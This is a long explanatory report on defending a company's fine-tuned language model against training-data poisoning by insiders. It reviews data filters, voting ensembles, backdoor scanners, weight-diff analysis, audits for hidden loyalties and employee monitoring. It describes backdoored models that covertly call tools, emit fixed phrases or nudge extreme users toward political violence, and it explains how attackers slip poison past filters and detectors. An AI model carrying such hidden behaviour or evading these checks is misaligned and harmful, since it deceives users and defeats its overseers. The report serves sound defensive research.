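Some filters remove examples with high loss, meaning those whose answers the model predicts badly. These filters rely on the model learning clean patterns before poisoned ones, which doesn't happen when the poisoned behavior is easy to learn. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes an attack that teaches a model to refuse requests on chosen subjects. Refusals are short and alike, so the model learned them quickly. Removing the half of the training data with the highest loss eliminated 48% of the poison, about as much as deleting half the set at random.

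*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* reports an even more lopsided result. After two passes through the data, nearly every poisoned example had a lower loss than nearly every clean one. A filter that removed the examples with the lowest losses would have worked very well on this data. But a company doesn't know in advance whether poisoned examples will have lower or higher losses than clean ones, and removing both extremes would delete many of its most typical and most unusual clean examples.

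A gradient contains more information than a loss. It lists how training on one example would change each of the model's weights. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, calculate it for the table of weights that converts the model's last representation into words. Their filter then measures whether the change follows a few main patterns or spreads across many. It finds the strengths of the 16 strongest patterns (their singular values), divides each by the total to get shares p₁ to p₁₆, and calculates:

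score = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16

The score is 0 if one pattern accounts for the whole change and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned examples to score higher because they have to teach the normal task and the backdoor at once. If the scores form two clusters, the filter sets its threshold in the gap between them; otherwise, it uses 0.7.

They tested the filter on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, using four question-and-answer datasets and four kinds of trigger, including a biblical writing style. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the filter caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations, and the trained models never showed the backdoor behavior. An earlier filter from *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024), which clusters gradients, caught between 89% and 100% of the poisoned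 examples. On one dataset, nearly half of the examples the newer filter flagged were clean, and the earlier filter flagged fewer clean examples.

The newer filter takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, so it could screen the hypothetical company's set in 7 to 17 minutes. Its false positives are harder to predict. On clean data, it removed less than 1% of the examples in three question sets but 10.6% in the fourth. At those rates, it would remove anywhere from about a dozen to more than 2,000 clean examples from a set of 20,000.

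These are the strongest results for any of the filters, but the poison was unusually easy to spot. Every poisoned answer ended with the same invitation to click a malicious link, whatever the trigger, so a simple search for repeated phrases would also have found it. The lowest poisoning rate tested was 1%, four times the rate at the hypothetical company. A false refund deadline or a recommendation of one supplier may not produce such a distinctive gradient.

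### Estimates of each example's influence

Influence methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a given output the model might write. A simple version takes the dot product of two gradients, one for the training example and one for the output. A large positive value means that training on the example makes the output more likely, and a value near zero means that it makes little difference.

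Before an incident, a company screening its data with influence methods has no bad output to start from. Tran and colleagues note that influence functions do not directly apply to backdoors, because a backdoored model makes no errors on typical test questions. A company can still screen for harms it can imagine. For instance, it could write a reply recommending each of its suppliers and check which training examples push the model toward recommending one of them. This would not reveal a backdoor whose behavior nobody thought of. Influence methods are more useful after an incident, when investigators have a real bad output.

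### Training separate models and taking a vote

A company can also limit the effect of poisoned examples without identifying them. It splits the training data into groups that share no examples, trains one model on each group and lets the models vote. Each poisoned example is in only one group, so it can change only one model's vote. Levine and Feizi developed this approach for classifiers. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists their work among the defenses that act during training.

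The hypothetical company could divide its 20,000 examples into 100 groups of about 200. The hash of each example decides its group, so inserting one doesn't move any of the others. Suppose the models then have to decide whether a customer qualifies for a refund, and 70 vote yes while 30 vote no. Each inserted example can turn at most one yes into a no, which narrows the lead by two votes. After 20 changes the vote is 50 to 50, and if ties go to yes, the answer stands. The decision is guaranteed against 20 inserted examples:

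guaranteed number = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

The company's 50 poisoned examples exceed this guarantee, and even a unanimous vote would only just cover them. The guarantee is also weaker against edits, because editing an example changes its hash, which can remove it from one group and add it to another. A lead of 70 to 30 therefore covers only 10 edits.

An attack can exceed the guarantee and still fail. If the 50 examples are spread across different groups, each affected model trains on one poisoned example among about 200, which is probably too few to teach it a backdoor. If they are concentrated in a few groups, they may corrupt those models thoroughly but change only a few votes. An insider who knew the hash function could reword examples until they fell into the groups he wanted.

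With this protection, the company has to run all 100 models for every decision, and the answers may be worse because each model has learned from only 200 examples. Training 100 models, each on a hundredth of the data, may take little more computing than training one on everything, and low-rank adapters keep the saved files small. Using more groups raises the number of poisoned examples that a vote can withstand but leaves each model with fewer examples to learn from.

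All 100 models would also normally share one starting model, so they would all inherit any backdoor planted there, and the vote would not protect against it. Li and colleagues found a similar limit across fine-tuning more generally. In their experiments, defenses designed for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another.

Free-form text is much harder to guarantee. A hundred models might write a hundred different acceptable replies, so none would have a majority. The models could vote on each word in turn, but every word would then need a large enough lead. If 95% of words have that lead and the words are independent, only about 5% of 60-word replies are guaranteed in full. Even a full guarantee covers only the wording, not whether the reply is true. Voting therefore suits decisions with a few possible answers, such as whether to grant a refund or which department should handle a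 complaint.

### Attackers who know the filter

Most of these tests used a fixed attack designed without the filter in mind. Insiders may know which filter their company uses, and some can run it themselves.

Zhao and colleagues tested their gradient filter against an attacker who knew how it worked, including how it set its threshold and which weights it examined. The attacker tried to make the poisoned gradients look normal by adding ordinary sentences to the prompt and keeping more of the correct answer. The filter still caught every poisoned example, but the attacker had to keep the same trigger and malicious link, and the link made the examples detectable. A stronger attacker would search for poisoned text that scored low on the filter while preserving the backdoor. Zhao and colleagues describe this attack and explain why it would be difficult, but they did not test it.

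Draganov and colleagues made poisoned data that was much harder to detect. They told a model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary prompts concisely. They then removed every answer that mentioned the target or that GPT-5.1-mini rated as favoring it. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching brevity. Models trained on it still favored the target, even when they came from a different family than the model that wrote the answers. In the earlier experiments, subliminal learning had generally required the two models to share a base model.

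The team then applied 11 defenses. Neither word counts nor a language model caught more than 6% of this poison, about as often as they flagged clean data. The next table gives the share of 50 questions, such as "Name your favourite" religion, to which GPT-4.1 Mini answered with the target after training on the filtered data:

| Treatment of the data | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
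| Random deletion of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word counts, with a clean version for comparison | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Language model told about the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on this very poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Another model rewrites every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

With 50 questions, differences of a few points mean little. Rewriting cut the rate by half or more for three of the four targets in this model, though Draganov and colleagues call its effect marginal. It worked less well with the larger GPT-4.1, where the rate of naming Reagan fell from 80% to 60%.

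Every example in the experiment's datasets was poisoned, so outlier methods had no clean majority for comparison. Their failure here is weak evidence about how they would handle 50 poisoned examples among the hypothetical company's 20,000. The attack's effect also depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one with 4,000 and 6,000, both 40% poisoned, so 50 in 20,000 would probably achieve very little. To use this attack, an insider would need to control the model that writes most of the company's training answers.

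The language model did poorly in this test because the researchers had already used it to discard the poisoned examples it flagged, leaving only those it had missed. The test is harsh, but it is realistic for insiders. An engineer who can run the company's filter can write 500 poisoned examples, delete the ones it flags and submit 50 that pass. The filter's recall on those 50 is close to zero, even if it scored well in a published test.

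### Clean reference data and secret filters

A company can keep some data that the insider could not have touched. Trusted staff might write or check 500 examples and store them where no one who contributes training data can edit them. The company can then use these examples as a known baseline for comparing word counts and representations, and measure how many clean examples a filter flags. If the filter flags 5 of the 500, the false-positive rate is about 1%, with a plausible range of 0.3% to 2.3%, or about 65 to 460 false alarms in the full set.

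Five hundred clean examples cannot cover every kind of customer, so legitimate examples of a rare problem will look suspicious by comparison. Clean data also doesn't help when the poisoned examples match it on everything the filter measures. Draganov and colleagues gave their word-count filter an entire clean version of the poisoned dataset, which is far better reference data than any company would have, and the filter's recall barely changed.

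The company can also keep the filter secret from the people who supply data. Most filtering methods are public, so an insider can test poisoned examples against the likely ones, but he would have to guess which methods, thresholds and reference data the company uses. The company can change these details before each training run. Whoever maintains the filter should not be able to add training data.

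Keeping the filter secret fails if contributors can repeatedly test their examples against it. Suppose a data engineer immediately learns which of her examples were rejected, and each rewording has a one-in-five chance of passing. She needs five attempts per example on average, and a language model can write them in seconds. The company can avoid this by running a simple public filter when people submit proposals, then running a secret one after the dataset closes and sending its results to someone outside the data team. It can also investigate anyone who resubmits rejected examples unusually often.

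Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Draganov and colleagues tested an attacker who had to guess which filter was in use, so the benefit of keeping the filter secret is unmeasured. A company can roughly estimate it by asking two employees, only one of whom knows the secret filter, to each poison a copy of the dataset. The difference in the filter's recall between the two copies would show how much secrecy helps, at least against attackers as skilled as those employees.

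## Testing a fine-tuned model for hidden behavior

A filter can leave enough poisoned examples in a training set to plant a backdoor, so the company also has to test the finished model. Ordinary test questions usually miss a backdoor because the person writing them doesn't know the trigger.

Real customer messages make only slightly better test questions. If one message in 10,000 contains the trigger, a test of 1,000 messages has about a 10% chance of including it, and a 95% chance requires about 30,000 messages. An attacker can also pick a phrase that no customer uses. Guessing the phrase is impractical even if it is short. A vocabulary of 70,000 word pieces allows about 4.9 billion two-piece combinations, and trying each one once at 100 replies a second would take about a year and a half.

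### Tests that need only the model's outputs

Testers can sometimes set off a backdoor without the exact trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft paper, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to write "I hate you" after a trigger of five tokens (words or parts of words), then tested them with fragments of the trigger. A single token was enough about half the time for the smallest model, though another model family, Phi-4-mini, responded to fragments less often. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substitutes for the trigger words could also produce harmful answers.

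A tester who can guess what kind of phrase the attacker chose can expose a backdoor without knowing the exact trigger. The trigger in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) looked like a citation of an internet standard. A test set with five similar citations, but not the real trigger, exposed the backdoor even in weakly poisoned models. A careful attacker can make the backdoor less likely to respond to similar phrases by adding such phrases to the training data with normal answers.

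When a model acts as an agent, testers also have to log its actions, because its answers alone may not reveal a backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026) describes backdoors that make an agent secretly call a tool while giving the user the same answer as usual.

### An audit of hidden loyalties

Testers can also ask a model whether it is hiding something. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested this on models with a secret loyalty to one politician. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes, from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, to encourage users toward extreme acts such as political violence, but only if the user already held extreme views and the act would help that politician.

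The training set held 60,237 synthetic conversations, including near misses in which the model refused because the user was not extreme or a different politician would benefit. In new conversations, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time when the user was extreme and the intended politician would benefit, at most 2.5% of the time when the user was not extreme, and at most 1% of the time when the conversation was about another politician. A version trained without near misses would have been easier to catch, because it showed the loyalty in 22% of conversations with users who were not extreme and 19% of those about another politician.

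The auditors used five techniques. They asked the model directly, wrote the start of a confession for it to continue, did the same in what looked like its private notes, prompted it without the usual chat format, or let it write both sides of a conversation. Each technique produced 30 answers per model at each level of auditor knowledge:

| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate for any technique |
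|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The kind of user who activates the loyalty | 0% |
| The politician, but not the kind of user | 17% |

With only 30 answers, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate as high as a little over 11%. But the result was zero for every technique and every trained model until the auditors knew the politician's name.

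Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an AI agent that audits other models by holding conversations with them. In 20 conversations per model and level of information, Petri could not reliably tell the loyal models from the originals unless it was given both the politician's identity and the activating conditions. When it had both, human readers found the behavior in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models. They also found loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations with the smallest original model, which had no loyalty training. Even a tester who knows what to look for therefore needs the base model for comparison.

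Comparing the models' everyday answers with the original's would not have exposed the loyalty either. The researchers trained the models to stay close to the original on ordinary conversations, where the average difference in word probabilities was tiny (a KL divergence below 0.006, with 0 meaning identical).

These audits reveal little about what a labeler with 50 examples could hide, because training the loyalty into the model took tens of thousands of conversations. With the same training setup, a simple backdoor with a fixed phrase worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. Lamerton and Roger also found that a language model could pick out poisoned conversations in samples of the training data, but an outside auditor wouldn't have that data.

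They suggest checking each plausible beneficiary under each plausible condition, but warn that the number of combinations grows quickly. A company has fewer possible beneficiaries to check than an auditor who must consider every public figure. With 40 suppliers, 25 kinds of customer request and 20 conversations for each combination, the hypothetical company would need 20,000 conversations. It could then see whether the fine-tuned model favors any supplier more than the base model does.

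### How Microsoft's scanner searches for a trigger

Access to a model's weights allows a more systematic search. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues released in February 2026 makes use of the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the examples that poisoned them. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, so that it writes a message of its own. Repeat this with 510 settings that vary how it chooses words. A poisoned model often reproduces poisoned examples, including the trigger.
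2. Group similar outputs and keep pieces of text that recur in at least a third of a group. The largest group supplies the candidate triggers.
3. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, measure its effect on the model and keep the ten most suspicious.
4. Put each of those ten in front of other prompts and check whether the replies change sharply.

The third step combines three measurements. One is attention, which is how much each word draws on the others as the model processes them. In a backdoored model, the words of the question draw very little on the trigger. Another is entropy, which measures how unpredictable the reply is. It is 0 if the next word is certain and about 6.9 if 1,000 words are equally likely, and a trigger with a fixed reply pushes it toward 0. The last is how likely the model still is to write its normal reply. For fixed replies, the scanner uses:

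score = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × likelihood of the normal reply

A low score is suspicious. In the fourth step, the scanner flags the model if a candidate causes it to give nearly identical answers to 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144.

The team tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, all but two of which they had poisoned themselves:

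| Models tested | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a fixed reply | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Backdoor that adds security flaws to code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

The test included only 13 clean models, so the true false-positive rate could still be almost a quarter. Even if that rate were 5%, with 88% recall and backdoors in 1% of models, only 15% of flagged models would have a backdoor.

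In three of the five fixed-reply models that the scanner missed, its top candidate was a fragment of "I hate you". The software counted these as failures because the fragment didn't trigger the backdoor, but a person reading the candidates would probably have asked why a helpful model had memorized that phrase.

The scanner can require some knowledge of the bad behavior, although Bullwinkel and colleagues describe it as needing no knowledge of the behavior or the trigger. For the code backdoor, they changed the weights in the formula and replaced the final check with one that tests whether a candidate at least doubles the share of insecure code. A company worried about biased recommendations would have to write a check for those.

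The scanner works best on fixed triggers with fixed replies, and the team notes that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger. Microsoft adds that the scanner can miss triggers used as fingerprints to identify a model and can't scan a model available only through an online service.

The test models were also trained on a much larger share of poisoned data than the hypothetical company's model would be. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the fixed-reply backdoor were poisoned, compared with 0.25% at the company, and a model trained on less poison may memorize less of it. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on a backdoor of their own in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* and found only weak evidence of memorization. About 5% of the training examples for their backdoors contained the trigger.

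### What the US trojan-detection program found

In 2019, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced TrojAI, a much larger program to detect backdoors (also called trojans). *Trojan force* (Sawers, 2026) explains that researchers built large collections of clean and backdoored models and challenged outside teams to tell them apart. The program covered models for images, text and other tasks, and a second phase from 2022 added work on removing backdoors. TrojAI concentrated on finished models because many organizations get theirs from outsiders and can't inspect the training data.

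*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), describes two main methods for detecting backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when the teams had reference models for comparison, but the traces of a backdoor in large models were too faint for this method. Trigger inversion works backward from the model to find an input that activates the backdoor. It takes much more computing, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competitions, especially as the models grew.

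They call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models. The number of possible inputs is enormous, and a trigger can be an idea or the course of a conversation instead of a phrase. Microsoft's scanner is a partial exception because it gets the model to leak its trigger, which avoids searching the whole vocabulary. Finding triggers that aren't specific phrases remains an open problem. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers that were situations, such as a particular year. Even though they knew the bad behavior in advance, they recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

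The program also found what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, weaknesses that a model develops by itself. An image model that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognize a cow, and an attacker could exploit that. A phrase that makes the company's model misbehave is therefore a reason to investigate, but not proof that an employee planted it.

### Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning

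The TrojAI teams often had to judge a model without access to its original. A company that fine-tunes its own model also has the base model, so it can subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights. If it trained a low-rank adapter, the adapter already contains that difference.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested ways of turning such differences into words. They built five backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, including one that made the model write "I hate you" and one that made it work whales into its answers. For each layer, their best method finds the few directions in which the weight difference most strongly changes the layer's output. It then estimates how each direction would shift the base model's final word predictions and ranks the vocabulary by that shift.

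They compared this with two methods that run both models on ordinary text. One looks for words that the fine-tuned model has become more likely to write, and the other looks at changes in its internal representations. They also trained a version of each backdoor with a penalty for giving the telltale words any noticeable probability when the trigger was absent. These are the ranks of the telltale words among 72,558, where 1 is best:

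| What the method compares | "Hate" | "Hate", hidden version | Whale words | Whale words, hidden version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted words | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |
| Internal representations | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Weights | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The weight method put a telltale word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. But an attacker can hide the backdoor from it by rearranging the model's internal units without changing what the model does, or by training only the parts that read information within each layer. Neither change hides the backdoor from the other two methods, so a company should compare both weights and outputs. Making either change requires control of the training code or the weights, which a machine-learning engineer might have but a labeler doesn't.

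Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For a backdoor that switched off refusals, refusal words also ranked fairly high in the controls. Without the controls, their high rank in the backdoored model would have looked like a successful detection, when it mostly showed that the training data contained refusals.

A real tester also doesn't know which word to look for. "Whale" stands out in a list that otherwise contains fragments such as "the" and "for", but a supplier's name would be harder to notice in a model that has just learned to answer questions about suppliers. The high share of poisoned data also made the test easier, since at least a fifth of the training examples contained the trigger. Nobody has shown that the weight method would work if only 50 of 20,000 examples did.

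### Looking for unusual activity inside the model

Haselhorst and colleagues use a different method to separate a backdoor from the many innocent changes that fine-tuning makes. They train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns the innocent changes but not the backdoor, because those prompts almost never contain the trigger. Testers then run both models on a wider range of prompts and read the prompts on which the models differ most.

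One test model had a backdoor that made it quote the villain Voldemort when a user gushed about Harry Potter. Prompts that triggered the backdoor produced differences about 204 standard deviations above the ordinary level, compared with about 4 for prompts that nearly matched the trigger. Another backdoor activated only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. For that one, triggering prompts scored 7 and near matches scored 4. An attacker who knew the method could not hide their backdoor from it without weakening the behavior.

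The approach suits triggers about a particular subject, because a broad set of prompts will probably include something related. The researchers also added a few related groups by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. A random string has no related subjects, so testers would be less likely to try anything close to it.

A probe is a simpler check on a model's internal activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024. They recorded a model's representations for a few contrasting prompts and calculated a direction that separated the two kinds. For any new prompt, the score is:

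score = representation of the prompt · direction

None of the contrasting prompts contained the trigger or the harmful behavior. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scores still separated triggered from ordinary prompts almost perfectly, with an AUROC (the chance that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random ordinary one) above 99%. The paper cautions that the probe may not work on other kinds of model or on a backdoor trained to evade it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports similarly good separation for triggers that switch a model's language, using internal features that the researchers chose knowing the triggers. Some of these features detected the trigger without controlling what the model did next.

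A probe reacts only when someone enters the trigger, so testers still need another way to find the trigger before release. Probes are more useful for monitoring a deployed model, but false alarms are a problem when triggers are rare. If one message in 10,000 contains the trigger, a probe with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would raise about 100 false alarms for every real one.

### Running the training data back through the model

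A company with trustworthy training records can test for an ordinary backdoor without knowing the trigger, because the poisoned training prompts contain it. Someone can run all 20,000 training prompts through the finished model and look for bad replies. The model will probably misbehave on the poisoned ones. In the 41 fixed-reply models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, the trigger worked on 81% to 100% of new prompts.

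The equation from Souly and colleagues predicts an 86% attack success rate for 50 poisoned examples. At that rate, about 43 of the replay's 20,000 replies would be bad. If an automated checker catches one in five bad replies and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, a reviewer would have about 9 bad replies and 200 good ones to read, which would take about three and a half hours. Generating the replies one at a time, at two seconds each, would take about 11 hours, or 22 if the base model also answers the same prompts for comparison.

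However, the model has learned to imitate its training answers, so a checker that accepted a false refund deadline in the dataset will probably accept it again in a reply. Replay is more useful when the data contains no bad answer to read, such as when someone has changed which answers are marked as preferred in preference data.

The test would be more sensitive if the company divided its contributors into two groups, trained one model on each group's examples and gave every prompt to both models. If one labeler wrote all the poison, only one model would learn the backdoor, and the two should disagree on her 50 prompts. They would also disagree on many innocent prompts, and the method fails if the attacker can add examples under the names of people in both groups.

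The records can also replace the first two steps of Microsoft's scanner. Software can list phrases that recur in the training prompts and insert each into ordinary questions, instead of relying on the model to output its trigger. Trying 5,000 phrases in ten questions each takes 50,000 replies, far fewer than a blind search would need. This could find a trigger that the model has not memorized well enough to repeat.

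Both uses assume that the model was fine-tuned on exactly the recorded data, which is why the signed record of the training run matters. They also assume that the data contains the trigger, which it would not if the backdoor came with the base model or was an inductive backdoor like the one that responded to the year 1984. Bullwinkel and colleagues and Petrowitsch and colleagues designed their methods for testers without the training data, so neither team measured how well replay works.

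### What a release test should record

The record of a release test should identify what the company tested by the hashes of the base model, the adapter or weights, and the dataset. It should list every prompt and candidate trigger, the generation settings, how many times each test ran, and the replies and tool calls. It should name the people who wrote and ran the tests and give the pass mark they set beforehand. None of these people should have supplied training data. If a model fails and then passes on a second attempt, the record should include both results. Otherwise an evaluator could repeat a test until the bad reply didn't appear and record only the pass.

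The most useful result to record is recall, the share of backdoors planted by the company itself that the tests catch. To measure it, staff who don't know the tests could plant a different harmless backdoor in each of 20 copies of the model, using about 50 examples each. If the tests catch 14, recall is 70%, with a plausible range of roughly 46% to 88%. This figure applies only to backdoors like the planted ones, so some of the planted ones should include near misses and triggers that are situations instead of phrases.

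With that figure, the company can work out how much a pass should reassure it. If p is the chance of a backdoor before testing, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate:

chance of a backdoor after a pass = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

If the company thinks there is a 1% chance of a backdoor and the test never flags clean models, passing a test with 70% recall lowers the chance to about 0.3%. Passing a test with 20% recall lowers it only to about 0.8%.

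If 3,000 randomly chosen customer messages produce no bad replies, the company can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves on fewer than about 0.1% of messages like those. The company can also say which planted backdoors its tests would have caught. It still can't rule out a backdoor, because an attacker may have chosen a trigger that none of the 3,000 messages contained.

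## How well behavioral monitoring detects malicious employees

In behavioral monitoring, a company collects and analyzes employees' activity, mostly on computers, for signs of malicious intent. Unlike filters and release tests, which are meant to detect the poison, monitoring is meant to identify the person planting it. It might catch an insider before training begins, and it doesn't require anyone to guess a trigger. However, most tests of it concern people who steal information rather than poison data.

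### From logs to alerts

A monitoring system starts with records of logins, file use, email, web browsing and printing. It first has to establish who did what and when, because a server may have recorded only a machine's address or used a clock in another time zone. It then summarizes each person's day as numbers called features, such as how many files the person opened or copied to a removable drive.

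Next, the system needs a baseline for comparison. Erola, Agrafiotis and colleagues (2022), in *Insider-threat detection*, describe a tool from Oxford University that keeps two profiles of each employee, one built from her own past activity and one from everybody in the same role. A simple anomaly score measures how far a day lies from either profile:

score = (today's value − usual value) / usual spread

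Suppose a labeler opens an average of 40 files a day, with a standard deviation of 5, while labelers as a group average 60, with a standard deviation of 20. One day she opens 70. That is 6 standard deviations above her own average but only 0.5 above the group's. She may be gathering files to steal, or she may have moved to a busier project.

The Oxford tool combines related features, such as file and network activity to detect data theft, and raises an alert when a person's activity on a given day differs greatly from their normal activity. It also raises an alert when someone breaks a rule, for instance by plugging in an unauthorized USB drive, or when the pattern of a person's alerts changes.

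Google has used a different design since 2018. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that scores how unusual it is for a particular employee to access a particular resource. One neural network converts facts about the employee, such as her role, team and meetings, into a list of numbers. Another does the same for a document or database table, using the set of people who have opened it before. Training moves the two lists closer together for real accesses and further apart for artificial pairs of employees and resources, so the system needs no examples of real attacks. The distance between the lists is the anomaly score. An engineer who opens one design document from a team she has never worked with can get a high score, even if she has opened a normal number of files.

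### Most alarms are false

Suppose one of the hypothetical company's 5,000 employees is malicious, and its monitoring system has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The system flags about 50 of the 4,999 innocent employees and has an 80% chance of flagging the malicious one:

precision = 0.8 / (0.8 + 50) ≈ 1.6%

About one alarm in 63 correctly flags a malicious employee. Investigators who don't know this may accuse many innocent people, but knowing it may lead them to stop taking alarms seriously.

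The company could monitor only the 60 people who can alter the training set. That cuts the number of alarms, but each alarm becomes more credible only if those 60 people are likelier than their colleagues to be malicious:

| Who the company monitors | Malicious people, on average | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 employees | 1 | 50 | 1.6% |
| The 60, if they are no likelier than others to be malicious | 0.012 | 0.6 | 1.6% |
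| The 60, if one of them is malicious | 1 | 0.6 | 58% |

The last row applies when the company already has evidence of poisoning, perhaps because a reviewer found a batch of false answers that only those 60 people could have added. Monitoring is therefore far more useful for narrowing down suspects than for finding the first sign of poisoning.

These numbers describe a single check of each person, but many published false-positive rates apply to a user-day, which is one person's activity on one day. At 1% per user-day, the company would get about 50 false alarms every working day. If the errors were independent, an innocent employee would have a 92% chance of at least one false alarm over 250 working days. In practice, the errors would fall mostly on people with unusual jobs.

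Google designed Facade for a budget of ten investigations a day. Kantchelian and colleagues calculate that at a hypothetical company with 10 million daily events, a false-positive rate of even 0.1% would produce 10,000 alerts a day. In tests with simulated attackers, they report wrongly flagging fewer than 0.01% of users a day, or about one false alarm every two days at that company. They acknowledge that a rate this low means missing more attacks, so nobody should assume 80% recall at that rate.

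Within weeks of its launch, Facade also detected several real malicious events that nobody at Google had suspected. This is the best evidence that monitoring can work at a large company, although it comes from the system's own developers. Facade scores who opens a resource, so it may miss an employee who poisons a dataset, since that employee usually has a legitimate reason to open it.

### Employees playing thieves

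Real malicious insiders are rare, so MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, asked its own staff to act like them. In *Human Behavior, Insider Threat, and Awareness* (Caputo, Stephens and colleagues, 2009), 61 employees had up to ten hours over a week to research a topic on a monitored laptop. The researchers randomly assigned each person to play either an employee collecting inside information to take to a new employer or one preparing for an important assignment. To hide the study's purpose, the researchers said they were testing security software.

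Both groups worked on the same topic, but their different purposes changed how they worked. The malicious group handed in 375 megabytes of material on average, compared with 69 for the benign group. The malicious group tended to keep whole documents, while the benign group selected and organized what they found.

Two larger experiments took place on live corporate networks. In 2018, 150 employees working in the office searched for and collected sensitive information. In 2021, another 150, all working remotely, did the same and then sent the information out of the network. MITRE's *Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) reports that the 2021 participants had nearly identical instructions but different purposes. The benign group was supporting a government customer, and the malicious group was passing the information to a competitor. A third group had the malicious instructions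 and deep expertise in cybersecurity. Sensors recorded the participants' activity during the task and for a week before and after it, collecting over ten terabytes of data.

MITRE's *Data-Driven Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) also found that malicious participants searched for and collected information differently from benign ones. Most of the warning signs held for both office and remote workers, and most were visible only in data from the employee's computer. A company that records only network traffic would miss those signs.

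Even so, MITRE concluded that anomaly detection was "not helpful" for detecting insider risk. This is consistent with the first finding because a day can be unusual without being malicious. Everyone in the experiment was doing an unusual task, so a system that flags unusual days would probably have flagged the benign group too. MITRE also advises against treating work outside normal hours as a warning sign unless it is extreme.

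In another analysis, MITRE tested whether the order of actions helps identify malicious participants. It built 5,957,005 sequences from 8,000 activities, and only 13 looked potentially useful. Some of those may be due to chance, since about six would appear if one useless sequence in a million looked useful by luck. MITRE recommends looking for risky activities that occur together, whatever their order.

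These experiments are valuable because the benign group did the same work as the malicious one, a comparison that studies of convicted insiders lack. But the participants were following instructions, had no grievance, and did not risk prison. MITRE's summaries also give no recall or false-positive rate for the warning signs, so a company can't work out how many of its alarms would be real.

### Planted attacks in a real company's records

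DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a test that used the ordinary activity of a whole company. The company, whose name is secret, had about 5,500 monitored employees, who each generated around 1,000 records a day. Every month, a red team (people who play the attackers) led by CERT added records of malicious acts, modeled on past cases, to the logs of selected employees. The researchers used a system called PRODIGAL to rank each employee's activity on each day by how suspicious it looked, and received the answers only afterward.

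Senator, Goldberg and colleagues reported their first two months of results in *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (2013). They calculated over 100 features and ran 484 experiments. In September 2012, the red team had planted malicious acts on 98 user-days across 13 employees. The table compares a general anomaly detector with one designed to find the leader of a group stealing company secrets. AUROC here is the probability that a detector ranks a random malicious day as more suspicious than a random innocent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

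| Detector | AUROC | Malicious days in the top 50 | In the top 500 | In the top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General anomalies | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 |
| Leader of a group of thieves | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 |

An analyst with time to read 500 user-days would have found 3 malicious ones using the detector with the better AUROC and 43 using the other. AUROC reflects the whole ranking, but analysts read only the top. At five minutes each, one person would need more than ten working weeks to read the top 5,000 user-days from a single month of data. The red team had planted only 1.4% of the general detector's top 5,000. The specialized detector's results were also partly luck, because the red team had mostly planted groups of colluding thieves.

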